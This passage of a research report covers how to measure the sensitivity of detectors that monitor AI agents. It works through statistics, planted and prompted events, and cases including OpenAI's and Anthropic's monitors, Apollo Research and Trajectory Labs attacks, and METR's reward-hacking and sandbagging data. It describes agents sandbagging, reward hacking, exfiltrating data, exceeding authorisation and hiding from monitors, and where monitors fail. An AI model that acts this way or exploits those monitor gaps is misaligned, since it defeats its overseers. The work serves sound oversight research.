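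### Too few examples, overlapping scores and shifted data

Gao's detectors fell short for three reasons, and each has a different remedy.

In the web agent setting, Gao had 23 harmless examples. A 10% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 29, and 23 are enough only for a limit of 12.2%. The method therefore set no threshold, and the detector raised no alarms. A careless writer could have reported this as a false-alarm rate of zero. Collecting more harmless examples would let the method set a threshold.

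For refusals, there were plenty of harmless examples. With the threshold set at the 12th highest of 372 harmless scores, false alarms stayed below the limit, but the activation probe missed 28% of the refusals because many of them scored no higher than ordinary requests. More harmless examples would have improved sensitivity only slightly. It rose from 71.9% to 74.8% with an ordinary, uncertified 5% threshold, which is roughly what a very large sample would allow.

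When scores overlap, a better detector is needed. Gao tried training one to separate the scores at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC was lower than the original detector's (0.918 compared with 0.934), but at the 10% limit its sensitivity was higher (81.1% compared with 77.8%) and it raised fewer false alarms. This is only weak evidence that the approach works, because a version aimed at rates below 5% did worse than the original, and Gao had already seen the test results by then.

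*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) separates the same two problems in a system that silences false alarms in intensive care. The paper reports how many labelled examples would be enough for each limit on the system's risk of error. On one data set, a 5% limit required 2,000 examples when the team chose among 59 candidate settings and 4,000 when it chose among 885, because trying more settings gives more chances for one to pass by luck. With 59 settings, no number of examples would have been enough for a 1% limit, because the system's error was higher than 1%.

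The third problem, shifted data, appeared in AgentDojo at the 10% limit. Gao could say with 95% confidence, from 100 harmless examples, that the activation probe's false-alarm rate was at most 8.9%. On the test, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the other two detectors each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had come from the same source as the first 100, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. Gao concludes that the two sets of examples differed. They came from different user tasks, and false alarms were concentrated in certain kinds of task. At the 5% limit, both of the text detector's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack.

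A second possible explanation is that cases sharing a user task are probably related, so 100 of them could carry much less information than 100 independent cases. The threshold would then have been less reliable than the calculation implied, even without a shift. Under either explanation, the threshold needed cases from a wider range of tasks, because adding more from the same few tasks would not have helped.

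In real use, the data will shift whenever a company changes the agent, its tools or its users. Deng recommends setting a new threshold after any such change. Another option is a threshold that keeps adjusting itself to hold the share of alarms constant. According to *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026), this keeps the false-alarm rate on target when the data shift. But the threshold also adapts to a real fault that develops slowly, so the alarm rate looks normal as the fault develops. That makes it a poor choice for an agent whose behaviour might get worse gradually.

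The four settings in Gao's single-author audit are not a random sample, so they don't show how often activation detectors fail in general. The two agent tests used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and covered one kind of attack in AgentDojo and one application in the web test. The AgentDojo test also had only 38 events, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

The audit's false-alarm limits are also much too loose for a detector of rare behaviour. If the behaviour occurred once per 100,000 actions, a detector with 72% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 7,000 false alarms for every true one. Certifying a limit of 0.02% would take nearly 15,000 independent harmless cases, 150 times as many as Gao had in AgentDojo.

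## Finding natural events and estimating the ones that were missed

Since reviewers usually see only what a detector flags, the natural events they confirm are mostly ones it caught.

### Why flagged cases cannot give sensitivity

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 actions and reviewers confirm that 90 of them are dangerous, so 9% of its alarms are real. Its sensitivity, the share of all dangerous actions that it flags, also depends on how many it missed. The team can't tell from these reviews whether that number is ten or ten thousand. If the team calculates sensitivity from only the reviewed actions, the result is always 100%, because the detector flagged all of them.

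Doctors call this verification bias. It also arises when reviewers check some unflagged cases but a larger share of the flagged ones. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 people, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 turn out to have cancer. Among the people with biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans have a biopsy, compared with three quarters of those with abnormal scans, so the calculation leaves out most of the cancers the scan missed.

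The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, scales each group up to its full size:

sensitivity = N₁r₁ / (N₁r₁ + N₀r₀)

N₁ is the number of flagged cases, and r₁ is the share of reviewed flagged cases that are real events. N₀ and r₀ are the same figures for unflagged cases. In the example, 100 × 50/75 gives about 67 cancers with abnormal scans, and 400 × 5/40 gives 50 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

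The correction assumes that reviewers choose actions at random within each group. If they pick unflagged actions that look suspicious, r₀ will be too high and the estimated sensitivity too low.

Even with random selection, the corrected sensitivity can depend on one or two cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, it would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. A single missed case among its 435 participants would have lowered the figure to 70%.

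### When 10,000 checks find nothing

When events are rare, reviewers will usually find none in a sample of unflagged actions. Suppose the detector that caught 90 events left 10 million actions unflagged, and reviewers find no events in a random sample of 10,000 of those. The correction gives a sensitivity of 100%, but by the rule of three, as many as 3 in 10,000 unflagged actions could be dangerous, or 3,000 of the 10 million. The true sensitivity could be as low as 90/3,090, about 3%.

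A random sample that covers a share f of the unflagged actions misses all of k events with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% shows how many actions reviewers would have to check, finding nothing, to support a better claim:

| Minimum sensitivity, with 95% confidence | Most events the detector can have missed | Unflagged actions to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 37,000 |
| 50% | 90 | 324,000 |
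| 75% | 30 | 921,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.4 million |

At one minute per action, the last row is about 20 years of full-time work.

### Sampling by score

Missed events are probably more common just below the alarm threshold than among the lowest scores. Reviewers can divide the unflagged cases into bands by score and check a larger share of the higher bands. To undo the uneven sampling, they scale each band up separately:

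estimated missed events = Σ Nₕ × xₕ/nₕ

Here Nₕ is the number of cases in band h, nₕ is the number checked and xₕ is the number of events found. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for estimating how many rule-breaking comments a platform leaves up. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people make the final decision on each case checked.

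Suppose reviewers spend half of their 10,000 checks on the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged actions and find 40 events. They spread the other half at random over the remaining 9,995,000 actions and find none. The estimated sensitivity is 90/130, or 69%. The team now has 40 new events to study and knows that the detector caught at most 69% of the dangerous actions. But the lower limit on sensitivity is worse, because only 5,000 checks went to the low-scoring actions. Up to about 6,000 events could remain there, so the sensitivity could be as low as 1.5%. Sampling by score is a good way to find events that the detector nearly caught, but it provides little information about events that the detector scored low.

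*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., July 2026) uses a similar design. The team included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Their detectors, called scanners, are two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to look for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as an agent having access to the answers. An event in this study is a transcript with a confirmed flaw, so it isn't necessarily dangerous behaviour, but the sampling problem is the same.

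The team aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it represented. For one flaw, ambiguous instructions about the answer format, the GPT-5.4 detector caught 14 of 20 confirmed events, or 70%. Weighting lowered its estimated sensitivity to 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 51%. The estimate fell because reviewers had read a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts, so each missed event counted about seven times as much as each caught one.

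### Importance sampling

Instead of using bands, importance sampling gives every case its own chance of selection. If reviewers make n draws, and case i has probability qᵢ of selection at each draw, then

estimated missed events = (1/n) × Σ zᵢ/qᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 for an event and 0 for a harmless case. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) gives the theoretically best probabilities, from earlier work by Sawade and colleagues. For unflagged cases, qᵢ should be proportional to the square root of the chance that the case is an event. A case that is 100 times as likely to be an event should therefore have 10 times the chance of selection.

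Nobody knows those chances, so testers have to estimate them from the detector's scores, which are often badly calibrated for rare categories. One bad score can distort the whole estimate. Suppose a dangerous action scored so low that its chance of selection was one in a billion at each draw. If it still turned up once in 10,000 draws, it would count as 100,000 missed events.

Combining the two methods gives some protection when importance sampling alone does poorly. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide cases into bands and use importance sampling within each band. They tested how close this came to classifiers' true error rates. On a set of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, 100 labels gave about the same precision as 900 chosen at random. On a small breast cancer data set, importance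 sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination did better than both. On another set of digits, however, importance sampling alone was clearly better than the combination. The rarest errors in these tests affected 0.44% of cases, 440 times the rate of one in 100,000.

Testers can reduce the number of cases much further when they can generate new ones at will. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million random cases, but only about 100,000 with a method called subset simulation. The method keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the cases, generates more cases like them, keeps the top tenth of those, and so on, then multiplies the shares together. It can estimate how often a model would fail with a given mix of users, but it can't search a log of past actions. When the score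 is an imperfect guide to real failures, the correction uses the score's sensitivity, which is the figure a validation team is trying to find.

### Capture–recapture with two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, letting them go and fishing again. If a quarter of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. The same reasoning works for two detectors. Suppose the first catches 90 events, the second catches 60, and 45 events are caught by both. The second detector's events act as a test set for the first, which caught 45 of the 60, or 75%. If it also caught 75% of all events, there were 90/0.75 = 120 in total.

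In general, if the detectors catch a and b events and have m in common, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is ab/m. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, also give the Chapman version, which is less biased in small samples:

total = (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

variance = (a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

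For the two detectors, the estimated total is 119.7 events, with a standard error of 6.1. The 95% interval runs from about 108 to 132 events, so the first detector's sensitivity is between 68% and 84%. *Hepatitis A surveillance* used the same formulas to estimate the share of infections that each of two reporting systems had recorded.

This method gives a precise answer from reviewing only two sets of alarms, but it requires the detectors to miss events independently. If there were 200 events besides the 120 that neither detector could recognise, the counts of 90, 60 and 45 would stay the same, as would the estimated sensitivity of 75%. The true sensitivity would be 90/320, or 28%.

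More generally, if the detectors have sensitivities Se₁ and Se₂ and both catch a share Se₁₂ of the events, the estimated total is approximately the true total multiplied by

Se₁ × Se₂ / Se₁₂.

This factor is 1 when the detectors are independent. When they tend to catch the same events, it is below 1, and both detectors look more sensitive than they are.

Detectors built from language models are unlikely to be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The agreement was stronger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it risky to assume that a second company's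 model will miss different events, although mistakes on multiple-choice questions aren't the same as missed events.

The two detectors in the study by Mohl and colleagues can be used to check capture–recapture directly. For transcripts in which the agent had access to the answers, the detectors caught 52 and 32 of the confirmed events, and 53 between them, so they had 31 in common. Capture–recapture gives a total of 54, so by this estimate the pair missed only one event. The reviewers had confirmed 62 events, so the pair had missed nine. The true gap between the estimated and actual misses is probably larger, because flagged transcripts were overrepresented in the reviewed sample. With the weighted sensitivities, capture–recapture would give a miss rate of roughly 6% for the pair, compared with 25% according to the reviewers.

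Epidemiologists often recommend a third source. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that researchers need one to assess whether the first two are independent. A third detector could show that the other two overlap too much, but not that all three miss the same events.

A random sample solves the problem, because a case's chance of selection doesn't depend on how hard it is to detect. If reviewers check a random share ψ of all cases, the total is

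events the detector caught + (events only the sample found)/ψ.

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* that several detectors can be treated as one in this calculation, even if they tend to miss the same events. They also adjust for false alarms by multiplying the number of alarms by the share that are real. They applied the method to cancer recurrences in Atlanta, using a random sample of only 200 patients. For events as rare as one in 100,000, the method has the same problem as the Begg–Greenes correction. If ψ is one in 1,000, each missed event in the sample counts as 1,000, and the sample will usually contain none.

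### Reviewers who miss events

All these methods rely on reviewers to recognise an event when they see one. Vets have a similar problem when they try to show that a herd is free of an infection, because their tests miss some infected animals. To be certain, they would need a perfect test of every animal, as *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out. Vets instead test a sample and rule out infection above a chosen rate.

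If a share π of cases are events and reviewers recognise each one with probability Se, they find events at a rate of π × Se. Putting this rate into the formula for the minimum number of harmless examples, with δ again the accepted risk of error, gives

n = ln δ / ln(1 − π × Se).

At 95% confidence, the numbers of cases needed are:

| Rate to rule out | Perfect reviewers | Reviewers who recognise 80% | Reviewers who recognise 50% |
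|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 | 239 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 374,000 | 599,000 |

Mohl and colleagues used this calculation to plan their study. To rule out flaws in more than 5% of a benchmark's transcripts, they recommend about 75 transcripts if people grade them, assuming 80% sensitivity, and about 120 if a detector does, assuming 50% sensitivity. For a 2.5% rate, they give 99 transcripts for perfect graders and 199 for a detector with 50% sensitivity. These figures are too low and match a 3% rate instead.

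For the detector with 90 known events, reviewers who recognise only 80% of events would raise the limit on missed events from 3,000 to 3,750. But the formula treats their mistakes as random. If no reviewer recognises a certain kind of sabotage, checking more cases won't reveal it.

Reviewers may also miss the same flaws as the detector. In the study by Mohl and colleagues, reviewers could see the detectors' output while grading the test transcripts, which may have led them to overlook some of the flaws the detectors missed. Using a language model as the reviewer could make this worse. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

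Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many events they needed to measure a detector's sensitivity, and aimed for 100. With that many events and a sensitivity of 85%, they give a margin of error of 8.5 percentage points. The simple planning formula gives 7, which matches their lower limit of 78%. If one transcript in ten has a flaw, finding 100 events by random sampling requires reading about 1,000 transcripts. Even with extra sampling of flagged transcripts, they found only 62 events for the most common flaw and 10 to 20 for each of the others.

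### Harmless cases labelled as events

The opposite mistake can do more damage, because there are so many harmless cases. Suppose a test set contains 100 real events, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reviewers recognise every event but also label 1% of the harmless examples as dangerous, regardless of how the detector scored them:

| Harmless examples | False events | Measured sensitivity |
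|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

With 10,000 harmless examples, half of the examples labelled as events are false, and the detector correctly ignores nearly all of these. A larger test set makes the result worse. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, found the same pattern in simulations, where errors in the labels made sensitivity depend on prevalence, which it should not.

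Measured sensitivity may instead be too high if reviewers mislabel harmless actions as dangerous mainly when they look suspicious, because the detector will probably flag many of the same actions.

Reviewer errors have an even larger effect in a random check of unflagged actions. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of 10,000 actions as dangerous, they report 100 missed events. Scaling up to 10 million actions gives 100,000 missed events, and the detector's estimated sensitivity falls to 0.1%.

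*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives a formula that corrects for this by estimating the true number of events from the reviewers' error rates, but a team is unlikely to know those rates precisely enough. In the middle row of the table, reviewers labelled 200 examples as events and 9,900 as harmless. If the team knows that they mislabel exactly 1% of harmless examples, the formula gives the correct total of 100 events. If the team believes the rate is 1.5%, the formula gives 49, and at 2% it gives a negative number.

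A second review works much better, and it takes little work because it covers only the apparent events. If the second reviewer also has a 1% error rate, and their errors are independent of the first reviewer's, checking those 200 examples would leave about one false event. The reviewers need to work separately, since a second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict may just agree with it.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

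In March 2026, OpenAI described its monitoring system. According to SecurityBrief, the system produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of runs and none at the highest severity. OpenAI also said its detector had flagged every case that employees reported on their own.

Of these figures, only the employee reports bear directly on sensitivity. They work like the second catch in capture–recapture, and since the detector had already caught every reported event, the estimated number of missed events is zero. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. At 95% confidence, ten reports would show a sensitivity of at least 74%, and 30 would show at least 90%. These limits apply only to behaviour that employees notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. Both the employee and the detector might miss an agent that quietly weakened a security check,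 so the reports are weak evidence of sensitivity to hidden sabotage.

The 1,000 moderate alerts show that the detector responds to some kinds of misbehaviour, but we can't tell from them what share it catches. Staff provoked many of the alerts, so not all of them are natural events.

The absence of alerts at the highest severity is reassuring only to the extent that the detector can recognise such behaviour. If it catches half of all such cases, independently of one another, the chance of missing five in a row is 3%, so five or more are unlikely to have occurred. If it catches one in ten, 28 cases could have occurred without an alert. If a model has found a way to hide from the detector, it could do so every time, and the number of runs would then provide no reassurance. Staff had no real cases of this kind to test the detector on, so evidence of its sensitivity to them has to come from planted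 events.

For moderate misbehaviour, OpenAI could learn more from a random check of unflagged runs. Suppose there were 20 million unflagged runs and all 1,000 moderate alerts were real. If reviewers read 10,000 of the unflagged runs and found nothing, the detector could still have missed up to 6,000 events, and its sensitivity could be as low as 14%. Reviewers would have to read more than 500,000 unflagged runs to show that sensitivity was at least 90%.

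## What planted and elicited examples can show

When testers have no natural events of the kind they want to detect, they can plant some in the data or instruct a model to produce them. These are called seeded examples. Because testers know where every seeded example is, they can count exactly how many the detector misses. Whether that count applies to natural events depends on how closely the seeded ones resemble them.

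### How testers produce events

Testers can plant actions among the real ones that a detector checks. The detector and the reviewers who answer its alarms then encounter the planted action during ordinary work, so the test also shows whether reviewers take the alarm seriously. The planted action must not do any damage, so testers may change only what the detector and the reviewers see.

Testers can also instruct an agent to misbehave, let it work in a sandbox (an isolated computer system), and delete the instruction from the transcript before the detector reads it. Because the agent chooses how to carry out the instruction, the examples vary more than a list of planted commands. But some agents refuse or fail, and testers then have to decide whether the run contains an event.

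A company can also hire outsiders to write the attacks. Its own staff tend to test for dangers they have already thought of, and they may tune the detector to their own examples. Outside testers can withhold some of their examples so that staff cannot tune the detector to them.

### Airport screening and software testing

Airports have used live planting since the 1990s. Threat image projection software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into scans of real passengers' bags. After the screener flags or clears the bag, the software displays a message that the object was fictional and records the result. Hardly any screeners will ever see a real bomb, so airports need these images to measure how many bombs screeners would catch. The method works only while the images are unfamiliar, because screeners who recognise them will score better without being any better at finding real weapons.

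Software engineers use planting to estimate how many faults remain in a program. The method, called error seeding, is usually credited to Harlan Mills, who worked at IBM in the early 1970s. One person adds faults to the program on purpose, and others test it without knowing where they are. The estimate is

natural faults in total = natural faults found × planted faults / planted faults found.

Suppose an engineer plants 100 faults, and the testers find 80 of them along with 40 natural ones. Since they found 80% of the planted faults, they probably found 80% of the natural ones too, which would make 50 natural faults in total, with 10 still to find. This is capture–recapture again, with the planted faults as the tagged fish.

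The calculation assumes that planted and natural faults are equally easy to find. If natural faults are harder to find, and the testers found only 40% of them, there were 100 in total and 60 remain. The testers' counts would be the same in either case.

For an AI detector, the assumption greatly reduces the work of validation. In the earlier example, showing a sensitivity of at least 75% took 921,000 checks of random unflagged actions, with no missed events found. With planted events it takes 11, if the detector catches them all, because a detector with 75% sensitivity would catch all 11 only 4% of the time. But the 11 events support a claim about natural behaviour only if natural events are no harder to catch than planted ones.

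### Sensitivity depends on the mix of events

Some kinds of event are easier to catch than others. If wₖ is the share of natural events that are of kind k, and Seₖ is the detector's sensitivity to that kind, then

sensitivity in use = Σ wₖ × Seₖ.

Seeding can measure each Seₖ as precisely as testers like, but it provides no information about the weights, because the testers choose how many events of each kind to plant.

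Take an invented detector that catches 95% of attempts to send data to a stranger and 45% of actions that go beyond what the user authorised:

| Mix of events | Sending data out | Exceeding authorisation | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly data | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Mostly authorisation | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The detector is the same in both rows. A test with 1,000 planted events in the first mix would give a 95% interval of 88% to 92%. If real events came in the second mix, that interval would be 40 percentage points too high, and planting more events in the same proportions would narrow it without correcting the error.

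A real detector's miss rate can vary widely between sets of test examples. Auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions, but in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a miss rate of 81% on tasks designed to leave the limits of the user's request unclear. They attribute the gap to the different kind of task.

Detectors may do worst on the examples that matter most. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) studied seven detectors that judge whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. Catching a request that the chatbot would have refused anyway adds little protection. When each detector's threshold was set for 1% false alarms, the detectors caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. The ratio was 3.2 for both activation probes.

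Suppose a detector with that ratio catches 64% of refused requests and 20% of answered ones, and the chatbot refuses nine requests in ten. An ordinary test would give a sensitivity of 60%, but the detector catches only 20% of the requests that would have led to a harmful answer. AUROC wouldn't have shown this gap, since Karne found that it stayed above 0.85 for most of the detectors.

### Finding the weights, or doing without them

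A team's few natural events are the obvious source for the weights. Fifty events are too few to measure sensitivity well, but enough to show whether most real events involve stolen data or exceeded authority. However, the team probably found many of them with the detector, so they would over-represent the kinds it catches easily.

Suppose 200 natural events divide equally between the two kinds in the table. The detector catches 95 of the events that involve sending data and 45 of the other kind, so sending data makes up 68% of the events the team knows about. Weighting by these shares gives a sensitivity of 79%, when the true figure is 70%. The team can correct this by dividing each count by the sensitivity measured on planted events of that kind. This recovers the equal mix, since 95/0.95 and 45/0.45 are both 100. The correction amounts to error seeding for each kind separately. It can't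 help with a kind that the detector never catches, because the team will have no natural events of that kind to count.

A team that doesn't trust its weights can report the sensitivity for the kind of event the detector catches least often. A weighted average is never lower than its lowest component, so the detector in the table catches at least 45% of events under any mix of the two kinds. This guarantee holds only if the team has thought of every kind and planted events of each kind are as hard to catch as natural ones.

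Nobody knows in advance which kind of event a detector will catch least reliably, so a team needs enough events of every kind. To claim with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 95% for each of five kinds, it needs 59 events of each kind, or 295 in total, with no misses. Testing five kinds doesn't require a stricter confidence level, because the detector must pass all five tests. If its sensitivity is below 95% for any kind, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that kind's test.

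A good detector will usually fail such a test, though. If its true sensitivity is 99% for every kind of event, it has only a 5% chance of catching all 295. Allowing up to six misses in 234 events of each kind raises its chance of passing to about 95%, but requires 1,170 events in total. No team could collect that many natural events of five kinds, though it might well be able to plant them.

The lowest measured catch rate tends to underestimate the true rate for that kind of event. If a detector catches 80% of every kind, and the team plants 20 events of each of five kinds, the lowest of the five results will average about 69% by chance. Teams should therefore report the lowest figure with its interval, and ideally test that kind again on fresh events.

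### Severe cases and healthy controls

Medical researchers have measured what happens when a diagnostic test is evaluated on unrepresentative cases. A quick way to evaluate a test is to try it on people known to be seriously ill and on healthy volunteers. Severe illness is easier to detect, which raises the measured sensitivity, and healthy volunteers have fewer of the other complaints that cause false alarms. Doctors call the resulting error spectrum bias because the study leaves out the middle of the spectrum, where diagnosis is difficult.

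Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests. They compared studies of the same test that did and didn't have a given flaw, using the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = [Se/(1 − Se)] / [F/(1 − F)].

The odds ratio is the odds of an alarm for an event divided by the odds of an alarm for a harmless example. Studies that compared patients with a separate group of controls found odds ratios three times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5) as those found in studies of ordinary clinical populations.

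If the false-alarm rate stays the same, overestimating the odds ratio by a factor of three would make a detector that misses a quarter of events appear to miss a tenth. The detector's true sensitivity is 75%, so its odds of catching an event are 3 to 1. Tripling those odds gives 9 to 1, which is a sensitivity of 90%.

Lijmer and colleagues also found that studies that didn't describe their patients had better results, with odds ratios 1.4 times as high as those of studies that did. A detector test that doesn't describe its planted events deserves similar suspicion.

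*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of sources of bias, compares these results with those of a larger 2006 analysis of 487 studies. For the extreme design, with severe cases and healthy controls, the larger analysis found odds ratios 4.9 times as high. Only five studies used that design, so the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37 and doesn't rule out that the design had no effect. The exaggeration was severe for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol.

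The evidence is better for the direction of the bias than for its size. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found that case–control design and disease severity both had consistent effects, generally stronger for sensitivity than for false alarms. There is no standard correction from medicine that a team could apply to AI detectors.

Bias can also make a test look worse than it is. This happens when researchers leave out the obvious cases, perhaps because the definitive test is expensive and wasn't needed to confirm them. Attacks written specifically to find a detector's weak points can have the same effect.

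The healthy-control problem is easy to fix for AI detectors. Ordinary traffic supplies thousands of harmless examples, including ones that look dangerous, so testers don't need artificially clean ones. The severe-case problem is much harder to fix, because testers who plant an event naturally choose one that everyone agrees is dangerous.

### Dangerous commands planted in front of 1,053 testers

The largest published planting study of an AI detector compares auto mode with the human approval it replaced. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The company told the testers that it was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it had no effect because only the text had changed.

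The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The remaining entries follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
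| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode and the testers judged the same commands, so neither had an easier set. Only the 806 commands on which they disagreed matter for the comparison. If they were equally good, those commands would split about evenly, and a split of 800 to 6 would be practically impossible by chance. The difference in sensitivity is 75 percentage points, give or take 3.

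The 89% figure is less reliable as a measure of sensitivity. Treating the 1,053 commands as independent gives an interval from 87% to 91%. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted, and if the testers saw the same few repeatedly, the study provides far less information about the detector than 1,053 independent commands would.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, like the severe cases in the medical studies. Most of the real misses that Anthropic examined depended on whether the user had consented, which users can judge better than auto mode because they know what they meant. A study that planted actions slightly beyond the user's request might find a much smaller gap between people and auto mode.

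The testers behind the human figure may have been more careless than people protecting their own files, because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. But real users aren't obviously more careful, since they approve 97% of permission prompts.

Planting the dangerous command at different points in a session showed how testers' refusal rate changed as the session went on, which a separate test could not show. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

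Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model judged how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

The flagged sessions also suggest that auto mode is safer than manual approval, but the gap is smaller than in the planting study. Testers missed nearly eight times as many planted commands as auto mode did, while the flagged sessions differ by a factor of 2.6. The two figures needn't match, because people who approve actions manually may do different work, and the safety systems chose which sessions to flag. Still, one would expect a smaller gap if natural harmful actions are harder for auto mode to recognise than planted ones.

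### Attacks from outside testers

To test auto mode, Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data exfiltration, threats related to AI safety and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic changed the detector, mainly by giving it more information about the system it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

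On those unseen attacks, the detector caught about half of what it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of what it had previously caught. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of improvement, because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic used to make the changes. If the old miss rate on the unseen set was also 12%, halving it to 6% and then losing 2% of the 88% previously caught would give a new rate of about 8%, only slightly worse than the combined figure. So the changes seem to have worked on more than the attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate an interval for any of these rates.

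Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, and describes the attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real rate isn't necessarily lower, because an action can be malicious without being hard to recognise, and the real overeager actions that auto mode missed involved no malice.

Another commissioned test shows how an attack can fail to test the detector. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which the agent reads material containing an attacker's instructions, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with auto mode's checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average even with no detector. The result is good evidence that the complete system resists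 these attacks, but almost no evidence about the detector's sensitivity, because the agents hardly ever took the dangerous action.

### Runs in which a model was told to misbehave

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, needed labelled examples to check the detectors it uses in its own tests. It was looking for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by breaking or ignoring the rules of the task, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than the model could. METR's dataset, MALT, has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

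METR searched its existing runs for natural examples, using unusual scores, keywords and some automated labelling. It found 103 runs with reward hacking. It found no sandbagging, although in 32 runs the model gave up with plenty of resources left, which can happen without sandbagging. To get examples of sandbagging, METR had to prompt models to produce them. The dataset contains 1,505 prompted runs, with behaviour such as sabotage and selective refusals.

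When METR asked models to misbehave, the models' reasoning often referred to the user's instruction to sabotage the task, which would have made detection trivial. METR had a second model rewrite those passages so that the agent appeared to be acting on its own wishes. It edited the harmless runs in the same way, so that a detector couldn't tell the groups apart by signs of editing alone. All the sandbagging-related runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it followed such instructions much more reliably than the others METR tried.

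At a 5% false alarm rate, the best detectors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. If the reward hacking figure is based on the 103 natural runs, its confidence interval is roughly 80% to 92%. The sandbagging figure is based on about 1,500 runs, so its margin of error is only 2 points, but it applies to one model that was told to sandbag.

METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that a model might be able to hide its behaviour better. It therefore thinks its results may overestimate how well the detectors would do in practice. The detectors had also missed a few blatant cases of reward hacking that METR found by other means, so natural events are not always subtle.

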